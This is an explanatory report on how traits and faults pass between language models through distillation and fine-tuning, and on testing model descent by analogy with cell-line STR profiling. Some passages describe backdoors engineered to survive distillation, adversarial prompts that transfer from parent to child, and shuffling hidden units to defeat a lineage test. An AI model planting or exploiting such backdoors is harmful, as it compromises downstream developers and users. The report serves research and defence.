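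Much of this transfer was direct copying rather than subliminal learning in the strict sense. Even if no animal appears in the text, a teacher that loves bears can give the word "bear" a higher probability than usual, and the student learns to match it. When the researchers left animal names out of the loss, transfer fell sharply between copies of the same model and almost disappeared between a 160-million-parameter Pythia teacher and a 410-million-parameter Pythia student. The practical result for a developer is the same, because removing every mention of a trait from the text does not remove it from the teacher's probabilities.

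Some models were much better teachers than students. The 160-million-parameter Pythia passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them. Tang and colleagues compared versions saved during pretraining and found that models develop the ability to pass on a preference and the ability to acquire one at different times. A model that fails to pass a trait to a copy of itself could still pass it to another model.

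Most of the detailed tests used models with 160 million parameters and looked at preferences for animals, or in a few cases for trees and colours. Qwen3 32B, which wrote some of Olmo 3's training answers, is 200 times larger. The test models had also not learned to follow instructions, and transfer between different Pythia models was often strongest after the students had trained on numbers for so long that their general language ability had declined. The experiments show that unrelated models can pass on a trait, but their percentages are a poor guide to commercial distillation.

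### How numbers can carry a preference

The most developed explanation uses steering vectors. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of internal numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to shift the model's behaviour. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose that an instruction to love owls acts much like such a vector. The vector makes the model favour owls and, as a side effect, slightly changes which numbers the model outputs. A student that learns to reproduce those outputs also learns the vector, and the love of owls with it.

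To test this, the researchers averaged the difference between the teacher's activations with and without the instruction, which gave them a vector. As students trained on the numbers, their activations shifted in nearly the same direction as this vector. Adding the student's shift to a model that hadn't trained on the numbers gave that model the preference, and undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of the effect. When the researchers cancelled the vector inside the teacher while it wrote its numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student.

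The explanation also predicts which preferences will pass. Across 16 animals, students generally acquired preferences for those whose vector strongly changed the original model's favourite. Preferences for four animals whose vectors had no effect did not transfer at all. The explanation also accounts for why transfer between model families is difficult, since another model's vector for owls would have different side effects on numbers. *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 2026) likewise reports, from a preliminary experiment with random numbers and no teacher, that the numbers which push a model towards an animal vary between models, even when the models differ only in their random start or data order.

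A single vector cannot explain everything that students learn. On the task with the random neural network, Dubiński and colleagues optimized a vector directly on the correct answers. It matched the student on ordinary inputs, explaining 39% of the variation compared with the student's 38%. On inputs halfway between the whole numbers used in training, the vector's score fell to 11% and the student's to 29%. No written instruction came close to the student on this task. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also finds that students copy their teachers activation by activation, rather than moving in one broad direction of meaning.

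Researchers also disagree about whether subliminal learning depends on how the student is trained. Blank and colleagues saw it only when they used low-rank adapters (LoRA) and an optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to LoRA. In their Qwen experiments, transfer was strongest at a middle rank and disappeared with full fine-tuning. But Tang and colleagues produced subliminal learning in the 160-million-parameter Pythia with full fine-tuning and the simplest optimizer, so neither condition is necessary. Their model was much smaller, though, so full fine-tuning may still protect larger ones.

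Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends heavily on the system prompt. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers under the system prompt used in training. The rate fell to 12.9% with no system prompt, not far above the original model's 8.9%. The trait was still in the student's weights, so a tester who used a different prompt could wrongly conclude that it had not passed to the student.

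### Backdoors with a trigger

A preference can influence everything a teacher writes, but distillation data seldom contains a backdoor's trigger, so a student might never see the behavior the trigger causes. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) tested six published backdoors that make Llama 2 answer harmful requests. Each poisoned teacher was distilled into a clean Llama 2 model, which was trained to match the teacher's probabilities on Alpaca, a popular set of everyday instructions. The table gives the share of 300 harmful requests that each model answered.

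| Backdoor | Teacher, with trigger | Student, with trigger | Student, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 23.3% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| MTBA | 10.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| CTBA | 36.7% | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| Sleeper | 21.0% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| VPI | 19.3% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| RLHF-p | 93.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% |

The highest success rate in a student was 5.7%, and in half the cases the trigger made the student no more likely to answer. Most of the teachers' backdoors were fairly weak, but that can't fully explain the low rates, because the strongest one didn't transfer either. De Muri and colleagues attribute the failures to how rarely the triggers occur in Alpaca.

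They then designed a backdoor to survive distillation, and it succeeded up to about 60% of the time in students. This assumes that the attacker can alter the teacher's weights and guess which public datasets the user is likely to choose, and that the user trains on the teacher's probabilities. The 60% came from a test in which the attacker had prepared for three datasets and the user chose one of them. When the attacker had prepared only for Alpaca and the user chose it, the rate was 24%. A wrong guess usually weakened the backdoor without eliminating it.

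A hidden behaviour also passed to a student from another model family. When the behaviour was answering in French, a Mistral student of a Llama 2 teacher did so on 68.6% of triggered inputs and 3.3% of others. When it was complying with harmful requests, a student from the same pairing complied with 20.7% of requests with the trigger and 21.1% without it. That student had lost some of its safety training in general and had not acquired a working backdoor, so the rate with the trigger would have been misleading on its own.

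Dubiński and colleagues showed that a backdoor can pass from teacher to student even if neither the trigger nor the hidden behaviour appears in the training data. Their teachers answered in French when a prompt contained a woman's name, and the students trained only on lists of numbers. The three students answered in French to an average of 23.5% of prompts with women's names, ranging from 15.0% to 38.8%, compared with an average of 95.5% for their teachers. The students never answered in French when the prompt contained a man's name or no name.

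Conditions in this experiment favoured transfer. Teacher and student started from the same Qwen model, and the researchers kept the half of the lists most typical of the teacher. Training on text instead of probabilities took 50 times as much data, and the result peaked at 17.0% and ended at 8.5%. De Muri and colleagues also used closely related models and probabilities in their tests of published backdoors, so these two conditions are not enough to make a backdoor pass to the student. Nobody has yet isolated the cause of the different results.

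### Training methods that reduce transfer

Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, describe a method called liminal training that holds the student close to its original behaviour early on. Yanagisawa and other colleagues had introduced it in a 2025 workshop paper, and this fuller study followed in September 2026. At each point t in training, the student minimises

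L(t) = L_text + λ(t) × KL(p₀ ‖ p_S),

where p₀ stands for the original model's probabilities and KL is the same divergence as before. The weight λ is 1 throughout the first of three passes over the data, then falls steadily to zero by the end of the third. The student therefore pays a penalty for early changes that the task doesn't require, and can learn more freely later.

They tested it on five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using number lists and worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The table gives average changes from the original model, in percentage points.

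| | Ordinary training | Liminal training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the teacher's animal, after number lists | +3.0 | +0.2 |
| Probability of the teacher's animal, after mathematics solutions | +3.3 | +0.9 |
| Accuracy on mathematics problems | +23.0 | +22.2 |

Some results were weaker than the averages. Gemma, a small Google model that had acquired the most of the trait from the mathematics solutions, still gained 4.1 points under liminal training, down from 13.3 without it. Liminal training protected the Llama model but lowered its mathematics accuracy by about 7 points. Even so, the method worked more consistently than rewording the prompts or freezing the model's early layers. Applying the penalty only near the end of training did less to stop the trait and could harm performance on the task.

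Liminal training failed to stop transfer in Kitkana and Arora's digit classifier. The student learned more slowly at first but sped up again as the penalty faded, and its final accuracy was 49% instead of 55%. Removing the shared part of the gradient did stop transfer there, but this requires examples of the trait, so a developer who doesn't know which defect the teacher has can't do it.

*Inoculation prompting* has a similar limitation. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), the developer has to know the instruction that gave the teacher its trait, because the method adds that instruction to the student's training examples. Consensus decoding combines several datasets for the same task and suppresses traits that only a minority of them carry. This keeps a trait out of the final answers, but a model can still learn the trait from a single dataset. The method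 would not help if every dataset came from the same faulty teacher.

Liminal training can be used without knowing what the trait is, so it is the most practical of these methods for an unknown defect. Yanagisawa and colleagues found that it worked on animal preferences and on a habit of answering in French. It is not yet known whether it would stop a backdoor designed to survive distillation.

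## What faults do derivatives inherit when nobody planted them?

Fine-tuning often leaves a parent's accidental faults in place, as it can leave planted backdoors. Researchers have shown this most clearly for patterns of biased judgement and for weakness to adversarial prompts. Some derivatives have inherited their parent's political censorship, but others have inherited very little of it. Badly trained tokens can also spread through a shared component between models that have no common ancestor.

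A parent model and its child may share a fault by coincidence. Developers train on much of the same public web text, so unrelated models can acquire the same fault separately. An experiment therefore has to compare the child with unrelated models as well as with its parent. The results are evidence of inheritance only if the child resembles its parent more closely than it resembles the unrelated models.

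### Biases that follow the base model

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the influence of a base model from that of its fine-tuning data. They studied 32 cognitive biases, such as changing a decision because the question mentions an irrelevant number, including a few social biases such as stereotyping. For each bias, they compared a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers to matching questions that contained a misleading element, and scored the difference from −1 to 1, where 0 means no consistent bias.

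Their two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, came with different instruction data (examples that teach a model to follow requests). The researchers fine-tuned each base on each dataset, using three random seeds per pairing. If biases came from the instruction data, models trained on the same data would have similar scores, whereas biases from the base would produce similar scores in models that share it.

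Across all 32 scores, models with the same base were on average 11% closer to each other than to models from the other base. Models with the same instruction data were only 4% closer to each other than to models with different data. The same pattern appeared in six models that other developers had fine-tuned from Llama 2 and Mistral. The effect is modest, and it doesn't show which property of the base matters, because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as in training text. Repeating the fine-tuning with a new random seed also changed some individual scores considerably.

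Testing only the base models would have missed some of these biases. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03 before fine-tuning. After their original fine-tuning, they scored −0.32 and 0.50. When the researchers swapped the instruction data, most OLMo models stayed negative and most T5 models stayed positive. The base model largely determined the direction of a bias that barely appeared before fine-tuning. This resembles the dormant faults that Gloaguen and colleagues built on purpose.

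Earlier research on whether derivatives inherit social bias gave conflicting results. *From Global to Local* (2025) describes one study that found no effect of bias in the parent, and another that found an effect in image models only when the fine-tuning data was scarce or biased. In a third, on text models, bias in the fine-tuning data mattered more than bias in the parent. In *Bias after Prompting* (2025), Apple researchers found that social biases mostly remained when a developer adapted a model with a prompt instead of further training. The correlation between bias before and after adaptation was at least 0.94 for gender, 0.98 for age and 0.69 for religion. This is less surprising than bias persisting through further training, because a prompt leaves the weights unchanged. Still, none of the prompt-based remedies the researchers tried worked consistently.

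### Weakness to adversarial prompts

An adversarial prompt is text designed to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight chat models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, each on five harmless datasets of instructions, code or mathematics. They developed adversarial prompts on the original models and tried them on the fine-tuned versions. As a control, they tried prompts developed on unrelated models.

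In the first comparison, prompts from a model's own parent worked significantly better than prompts from unrelated models. With stronger prompts, many unrelated pairs also had success rates above 60%. Prompts developed on one Qwen model worked better on fine-tunes of a DeepSeek model than on Qwen's own fine-tunes. Much of the weakness is therefore common to chat models, and inheritance explains only the extra success within a family.

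How the derivative was made had little effect, although reinforcement learning from human ratings helped somewhat. The table gives the share of harmful requests for which a prompt worked on both parent and child, averaged over the eight families.

| How the researchers made the child | Success on parent and child |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 75% |
| Low-rank adapter | 77% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning from human ratings | 67% |
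| Fine-tuning, then quantization to 4 bits | 74% |

Without an adversarial prompt, both parent and child models refused nearly all harmful requests, so an ordinary safety test would not have revealed the weakness. Fine-tuning used only one pass over each dataset, but Tan and colleagues report similar results with other learning rates and numbers of passes.

Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues point out in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) that inheritance of this kind runs only from parent to child, because fine-tuning leaves the parent unchanged. In their experiments, children also kept the parent's improved fit to its training examples, so what a parent learned from one dataset can persist through fine-tuning on another.

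### Political censorship and attempts to remove it

Censorship is a borderline case, because the original developers probably trained it in deliberately. Chinese companies must follow content rules that cover some political topics, as Ozerov notes in *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (2026). But a company that builds on such a model did not choose the censorship. Qwen's users include Airbnb and Uber, according to CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*.

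Potential parent models vary widely in how they handle requests involving claims critical of China. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving harmless claims but only 18% of those involving claims critical of China. The drop was less than 10 percentage points for ten of the nineteen models tested.

Very little of the censorship in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, seems to have reached the six smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from it. DeepSeek built these on Qwen and Llama, using about 800,000 examples. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored, either by refusing or by reciting an official position, and that three Western models did not treat as harmful. The smaller models censored only 0.15% to 0.30% of these prompts, while DeepSeek-V3, which contributed to R1's training, censored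 13%. R1's own rate was 100% because the researchers chose only prompts it censored, which exaggerates the contrast.

A smaller comparison with unrelated models supports the same conclusion. *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) reports composite political bias scores of 0.359 for R1 and 0.246 for its 8-billion-parameter Llama student. Three models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored between 0.208 and 0.238, so the student's score was much closer to theirs than to its teacher's.

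Distillation can pass on censorship if the training data contains it. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples and trained a Qwen model on the mixture. The trained model censored 95.5% of 200 other prompts about Taiwan, while its scores on mathematics and science tests changed little. DeepSeek's own distillation data probably contained few censored answers. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless cites Naseh and colleagues as showing that R1's censorship transfers to models distilled from it. The censorship rates of DeepSeek's own distilled models barely support that claim.

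In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found far more censorship in one of the same students, the 70-billion-parameter model built on Llama. They got the model to list topics it avoids, generated six requests about each, and counted a topic as refused if at least half failed. The student refused a wide range of China-related topics, from Taiwan to human rights. Its Llama parent did not, so the refusals came from DeepSeek's training.

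The two studies used different prompts, and about 90% of the prompts in Naseh and colleagues' study came from Twitter and Reddit. The test software may also explain part of the disagreement. Both studies found that censored answers usually lacked the written reasoning these models normally produce first, and R1 answered most of the censored prompts once it began to reason. Software that starts the reasoning automatically could therefore hide the censorship.

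Perplexity, an American AI search company, fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter student to remove its censorship and released the result as R1-1776-70B. The new model refused none of ten groups of China-related topics at full precision, but all ten after quantization to 8 bits. Perplexity had tested the full-precision version but was serving customers the quantized one, a problem it had fixed by April 2025. The fine-tuning had apparently suppressed the censorship without erasing it, and rounding the weights brought it back.

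Two companies have recently tried to remove censorship from Qwen models, according to *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026), a report by the anoni.net community. After Interpretic AI edited the weights of Qwen3.8-27B, 4 of the model's answers to 113 sensitive questions in Chinese were censored, down from 98. Hirundo trained Qwen3-Coder to forget the behaviour, and the model's share of censored, slanted or propagandistic answers fell from 46.6% to 4.0%. Both companies measured their own work, and the report found no independent replication by 1 November 2026. Perplexity's experience is a reason for anyone using a quantized version of these models to repeat the tests on that version.

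Hirundo also reported a fault that users would be less likely to notice. When the system prompt identified the customer as an American defence contractor, a ready-made attack could break into 70% of the web applications that Qwen3-Coder wrote, compared with 59% for a Chinese defence contractor. Hirundo could not tell whether anyone had intended the difference. It also picked the task with the clearest gap out of eleven, so the difference may be smaller in other tasks. The gap was no longer significant in the modified model.

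Counting refusals can miss much of what a derivative inherits. Ozerov reports that most recent Chinese models rarely refuse political questions and often endorse official positions instead. Some fine-tunes of Qwen do this less than the original, but the tendency can still reappear. Some non-Chinese models occasionally repeat the same positions, so a derivative that does so has not necessarily inherited the tendency from its base model.

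The service that hosts a model can also distort the comparison. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1's answers about China diverged from those of a mostly Western group of models, but that a copy hosted on Amazon's cloud showed no such divergence. If researchers test the parent through one service and the child through another, they may mistake a difference between the services for a change in the model.

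### Tokens that a model barely learned

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, using a list that developers build from a sample of text before they train the model. If a string is common in that sample but rare in the training text, the model gets a token it has hardly seen and may behave strangely when that token appears. Fine-tuning rarely fixes this, because the model has a separate list of numbers for reading each token, and in many designs training changes that list only when the token occurs in the text.

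*Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) found significantly more of these under-trained tokens in GPT-J and Phi-2, two independent models that reuse GPT-2's tokenizer, probably because their training text differed more from the text used to build the tokenizer. Neither model descends from GPT-2's weights, so a family tree based on weights would not show the connection. The nearest parallel in cell culture is a contaminated bottle of medium, which can affect cultures from unrelated donors.

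Models that share a tokenizer can have different faults. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) found that different tokens misbehaved in two sizes of Llama 2 and in Vicuna-13B, a fine-tune of Llama, although all three use the same tokenizer. But GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which also share a tokenizer, had 1,827 misbehaving tokens in common. The problem persists in more recent coding models. *From Where Words Come* (2026) reports that 44% of the under-trained tokens in StarCoder2 came from variable names or parts of them, and that fitting the tokenizer less closely to a few large code repositories could prevent many of these.

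### When related models check each other

Developers often use one model to check another. If the two share a base, they may make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence. Researchers made a similar error when they used the prostate cancer lines ALVA-31 and PC-3 as a check on each other, although the two are the same cell line.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. Among 349 open models on another, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. On the second leaderboard, a shared architecture added 7.6 percentage points to the rate of agreement, and a shared developer added 6.6. A shared architecture is only a rough proxy for a shared base model,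 so closely related models may agree much more often. Two Llama models, one of them probably built on the other, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong.

A small calculation shows what this does to a second opinion. Suppose that two models each get 10% of four-option questions wrong, and let φ be the correlation between their errors. The chance that both are wrong on a question is

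P = 0.1² + φ × 0.1 × 0.9.

Let s be the share of those cases in which they choose the same wrong option. They agree on a wrong answer with probability sP and on the right one with probability 0.8 + P. When they agree, their answer is therefore wrong with probability sP / (sP + 0.8 + P).

| Second model | φ | s | Both wrong | Agreed answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 33% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
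| Unrelated, with similar errors | 0.5 | 60% | 5.5% | 3.7% |
| Close relative | 0.9 | 97% | 9.1% | 9.0% |

The values of φ are illustrative, and the values of s are the chance level, the average and the Llama pair's figure from the first leaderboard. Without a second model, the chance of error is 10%. It falls to 0.4% if an independent model agrees, but only to 9.0% if a close relative does.

Checking a model with one from another family helps less than one might hope. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their errors, even when their developers and architectures differ. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. These correlations probably overstate how alike the models are, because the models' errors on each question are measured against the same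 outcome. For example, two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring by 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Shared error may explain only part of the increase, because some of these applicants may have been poor matches for the job.

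Correlated errors also distort tests in which one model grades another. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. In Kim and colleagues' data, judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same developer or with the same architecture. The researchers recommend using questions with known answers to measure this error separately for each pair of judge and model.

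## Can a model's descent be tested as a cell line's identity can?

Anyone who has the weights of two models can usually tell whether they are related, about as reliably as a laboratory can tell whether two cell cultures came from the same donor. Without the weights, the available tests are wrong more often. For both models and cultures, it is easier to show that two are related than to show which came from the other.

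### How a laboratory reads an STR profile

A short tandem repeat is a stretch of DNA in which a short sequence repeats, such as GATA eight times in a row. The number of repeats varies widely between people. The *Assay Guidance Manual*, a handbook of laboratory methods from Eli Lilly and a US research agency, lists 13 standard sites on the human chromosomes, each with 19 to 94 known lengths.

A technician extracts DNA from the cells and makes many copies of all the sites at once with a chemical reaction called PCR. An instrument sorts the fluorescently dyed copies by length, to within about half a DNA letter, and software converts each length into a number of repeats by comparing it with fragments of known size. People inherit one version of each site, called an allele, from each parent. Someone who got 11 repeats at the site D7S820 from their mother and 10 from their father has the entry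 "10, 11" there. If the instrument shows only one length at a site, the laboratory counts one allele, because a cultured cell may have lost the other.

Laboratories also test amelogenin, a gene whose X and Y versions differ in length. Finding the Y version in a supposedly female line shows that the label is wrong, but its absence proves little about the donor's sex, since about 45% of supposedly male lines in one large collection lacked it. For years researchers used MDA-MB-435 as a model of women's breast cancer, but it is really M14, a melanoma line from a man. The line has two X chromosomes and no Y version of the gene, so the test doesn't reveal the error.

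The laboratory then compares the profile with a reference, ideally the donor's own tissue, but most laboratories have to rely on a database. The largest, Cellosaurus, had profiles for 8,159 human lines in August 2022. That was only about 8% of the human lines it described, based on the total of 102,000 that Souren and colleagues give for March 2022.

### Match scores

Cells change in culture, so laboratories accept an imperfect match. Let q be the number of alleles in the culture under test (the query), r the number in the reference, and s the number they share. The two common scores take their names from the scientists who proposed them:

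Tanabe score = 2s / (q + r)

Masters score = s / q

Suppose the query has 15 alleles, the reference has 16, and they share 14. The Tanabe score is 28/31, or 90.3%, and the Masters score is 14/15, or 93.3%. According to *Innovative use of forensic STRs for authentication of human cell lines* (2025), laboratories usually treat a Tanabe score of at least 90% as a sign that two samples are related, and one below 80% as a sign that they are not. For the Masters score, the limits are 80% and 60%. Scores in between need further investigation. Both scores in the example indicate that the samples are related. If one more of the query's alleles had changed to a different length, the Tanabe score would fall to 83.9%, which is inconclusive, but the Masters score would be 86.7%, still above its limit for related samples.

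A variant of the Masters score divides by the number of alleles in the reference instead, which helps with mixtures. If a flask contains HeLa and another line, its profile might have 26 alleles, including all 15 in a HeLa reference. The ordinary Masters score is only 58%, but the variant gives 100%, a strong hint that HeLa is in the flask.

These customary limits differ somewhat from the American standard, ANSI/ATCC ASN-0002. The *Assay Guidance Manual* reports that the 2011 version used eight sites and counted amelogenin in the score. A match of 80% to 89% meant that two samples probably came from the same donor, and 90% or more meant that they very probably did. The 2021 revision requires at least 13 sites and leaves amelogenin out. A score below 70% now means that a common donor is very unlikely, and a score of 70% to 79% between lines known to be related may indicate drift or a mixture.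 The 2022 edition made only editorial changes, according to ANSI/ATCC's *Authentication Of Human Cell Lines* (2022). ICLAC's *Guide to Human Cell Line Authentication* (2023) accepts a sample if its name agrees with the reference and more than 80% of the profile matches. ATCC's *Understanding the matching algorithm* is more cautious and advises further analysis between 80% and 90%.

The example would therefore pass at 80%, but it probably comes from a test of too few sites. Eight sites with two alleles each would give its sixteen reference alleles, and the current standard requires at least five more sites.

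In *Match criteria for human cell line authentication* (2013), Capes-Davis, Reid and colleagues measured how well the 80% limit works with eight sites plus amelogenin. They sorted profiles from four cell banks into 369 sets, each from a single donor. In 362 of the sets (98%), every sample had a Masters score of at least 80% against the set's reference. None of their 49,224 comparisons between unrelated lines reached 80%, and only four exceeded 60%. These comparisons covered 223 lines whose profiles were identical at two or more banks, so they left out the unstable lines that are hardest to judge.

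A low score can also lead to a sample's true identity. *Innovative use of forensic STRs* reports that a laboratory tested 91 samples it had frozen over 34 years and found that eight did not match their labels. One tube labelled PC-3, a prostate cancer line, had a Tanabe score of 25% against the PC-3 reference. A database search found a 91% match with a descendant of LNCaP, another prostate cancer line. The tube also matched the laboratory's own LNCaP cells.

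### Where the cell test fails

An STR profile identifies a donor, so it cannot distinguish two lines from the same person. The colon cancer lines SW480 and SW620 came from one patient, and a technician who swapped them would still get a perfect match for each. Gene-edited lines have the same problem. Those in the 34-year collection had the same profiles as the unedited lines the laboratory had made them from.

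Drift causes the opposite error, a poor match between true relatives. The seven sets that fell below 80% included the leukaemia lines CCRF-CEM and Jurkat, whose repeat lengths are known to change in culture. Many such lines have defective DNA repair. Scientists can also wrongly blame drift for a mismatch. Capes-Davis and colleagues cite the neural stem cell line T1, whose mismatch scientists attributed to unstable DNA when the culture was contaminated.

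The test needs a reference profile to match against. Souren and colleagues, who check cell lines for the *International Journal of Cancer*, received a profile for SPC-A1, supposedly a lung cancer line. SPC-A1 had no public reference profile, and the profile they received matched nothing in the databases. The journal asks authors in such cases to show that the profile is unique, and this one appeared to be. When the editors searched again two years later, the database had grown, and the cells turned out to be MHCC97-H, a liver cancer line. A profile that matches nothing is therefore weak evidence that a line is genuine.

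Old samples occasionally fill such a gap. In 2014 researchers confirmed the identity of M14 using serum kept from the patient since 1975. Most lines established before 2000 have never been checked this way, partly because nobody kept the tissue.

Cell lines from inbred mice are harder to tell apart. Breeders make the animals of a strain as genetically alike as possible, so lines from different mice of one strain can have nearly the same profile. In 2019, a consortium validated a test of 18 sites in the mouse genome on 50 common lines and found that unrelated lines had distinct profiles. But Cellosaurus held only 78 mouse profiles in August 2022, and Souren and colleagues' journal encourages authors to test mouse lines but does not require it.

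### What a file hash can prove

A user can check that a downloaded model file is an exact copy of the published one by comparing their hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, which is 256 bits long for SHA-256, and two different files will practically never have the same code. No test can show that living cells are exact copies. MCF-7 cells at two universities came from one ATCC lot and matched the same reference profile, but they behaved differently.

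A hash can identify only an exact copy of a file. Even a slight change to the weights, from a single training step or from quantization, produces a completely different hash, and so does saving the same weights in another file format. A company can use a hash to check that it has the publisher's file, but hashes don't measure degrees of similarity, so a different hash is no evidence that two models are unrelated. To test descent, researchers need something that survives training, as repeat lengths survive cell division.

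### Comparing weights

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, found such a trait in the order of a network's hidden units. A layer of a language model has thousands of these units, each with its own row of weights. Their order is arbitrary, because swapping two units along with all their connections leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Two models trained from separate random starts would therefore have similar units in the same positions only by chance. Fine-tuning changes the units but normally leaves them in place.

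The null hypothesis is that the two models' weights are statistically independent, as they are when the models began from separate random starts. To test it, the researchers take the same layer from both models and compute how similar each unit in one is to each unit in the other. They pair the units off so that the total similarity is as high as possible. Then they calculate the Spearman rank correlation between the positions of the paired units:

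ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [h(h² − 1)],

where h is the number of units and dᵢ is the difference in position between unit i and its partner. If every unit pairs with the one in its own position, ρ is 1. For unrelated models it should be close to 0.

Suppose a layer has five units. The first three pair with their counterparts in the other model, the fourth pairs with the fifth, and the fifth pairs with the fourth. The squared differences in position add up to 2, so the correlation ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this high between unrelated models. Of the 120 possible pairings, 5 reach 0.9, so the p-value is about 4%. In a layer with 10,000 units, a correlation of 0.1 would have a p-value of less than one in a billion billion.

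The researchers tried the method on 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, which make 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had extremely small p-values. One of the models was Llemma, whose developers had trained Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as in its original training. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, descends from Llama 2 70B.

An auditor can choose the rate of false alarms in advance. If the auditor calls two models related only when the p-value is below 0.001, about one unrelated pair in a thousand will be wrongly called related. This holds whatever data the models learned from, so two models would not look related just because their developers used the same web pages. The guarantee assumes that training treats all hidden units alike, which is normally true.

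Someone who wants to hide a model's parent can defeat this version of the test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning, which doesn't change how the model works. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that first matches units by how they respond to inputs, so it doesn't depend on their original order. This test doesn't give exact p-values, but its results were close to zero for every related pair they tried and spread evenly between 0 and 1 for 141 unrelated pairs, as true p-values would be. It also works on models of different shapes, and it identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had reused in the smaller Llama 3.2 models.

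A test of a model's descent has to allow for a publisher who is trying to defeat it. The biologists who developed STR profiling had little reason to plan for someone disguising a cell line's repeat lengths, since a line can become contaminated without any deception.

### Comparing answers

Many companies let customers query a model without releasing its weights. An auditor can then compare only the model's answers with those of a suspected parent. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions for this comparison, which avoids the problem of two models wording the same answer differently.

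To choose the test questions, the auditor first asks the suspected parent a large set of multiple-choice questions, repeating each one several times with its options in a different order. The auditor must be able to see the probability the parent gives each option. A question is kept only if the parent gives the same wrong answer in every order, the parent prefers that answer by a wide margin, and few unrelated models make the same mistake. Correct answers are poor evidence of descent because any good model may give them.

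The same questions then go to the suspect model, again with the options in every order. If there are K questions with C options each, the test statistic is

A = (number of answers that match the parent's choice) / (K × C).

An example with Qwen2.5-7B as the parent shows how much the selection matters. The table gives the number of questions, out of 40, on which each suspect made the same choice as the parent.

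| Questions | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a derivative | Qwen3-1.7B, counted as unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Picked at random | 32 | 21 |
| Selected by the method | 39 | 10 |

With four options per question, 10 out of 40 is what blind guessing would give.

Rare shared mistakes also revealed the origin of Llama 3-V, which misread the same bamboo characters as its undeclared parent. The new method is a systematic search for such mistakes and doesn't require the parent to have an unusual skill.

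No theory predicts how A behaves under the null hypothesis that the two models are unrelated, so researchers have to set the limit by measuring unrelated pairs. Across 770 pairs from 56 public models, a limit that wrongly linked 1% of unrelated pairs caught 87.8% of related ones. In a second set of 1,260 pairs, which varied the settings the models ran under, it caught 93.5%. Both results assume that the suspect model's owner does not recognise the test questions and change the answers.

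A false-alarm rate of 1% is high for a search. Suppose an auditor compares a model with 100 possible parents, including the true one. The test has an 88% chance of flagging the true parent, and on average it will also flag about one of the other 99. A flag is therefore slightly more likely to be wrong than right. The test is much more useful for checking a single suspicion than for searching a repository of millions of models. A laboratory can search thousands of STR profiles because chance matches are rare. Capes-Davis and colleagues cite an estimate that two unrelated white Americans would match at all eight of the older sites about once in 88 million comparisons.

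Another answer-based method, Model Provenance Testing, compares which token each model predicts next. Its null distribution comes from a set of control models known to be unrelated to the suspect, according to Ogawa and colleagues. A poor choice of controls would distort the result. For example, if the controls were much weaker than the suspect, an unrelated model of similar ability to the suspect might agree with it more often than the controls do and be mistaken for its parent.

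### Which model came first

All the model tests so far can show that two models are related but not how, just as an STR profile can't show how two cell lines from one donor are related. Agreement between two models is the same in both directions, so a strong match may mean that A is B's parent, that B is A's, or that both descend from a third model. A company that finds a backdoor in one of two related models needs to know whether the other is an ancestor that may have passed the backdoor on or a sibling that may never have had it.

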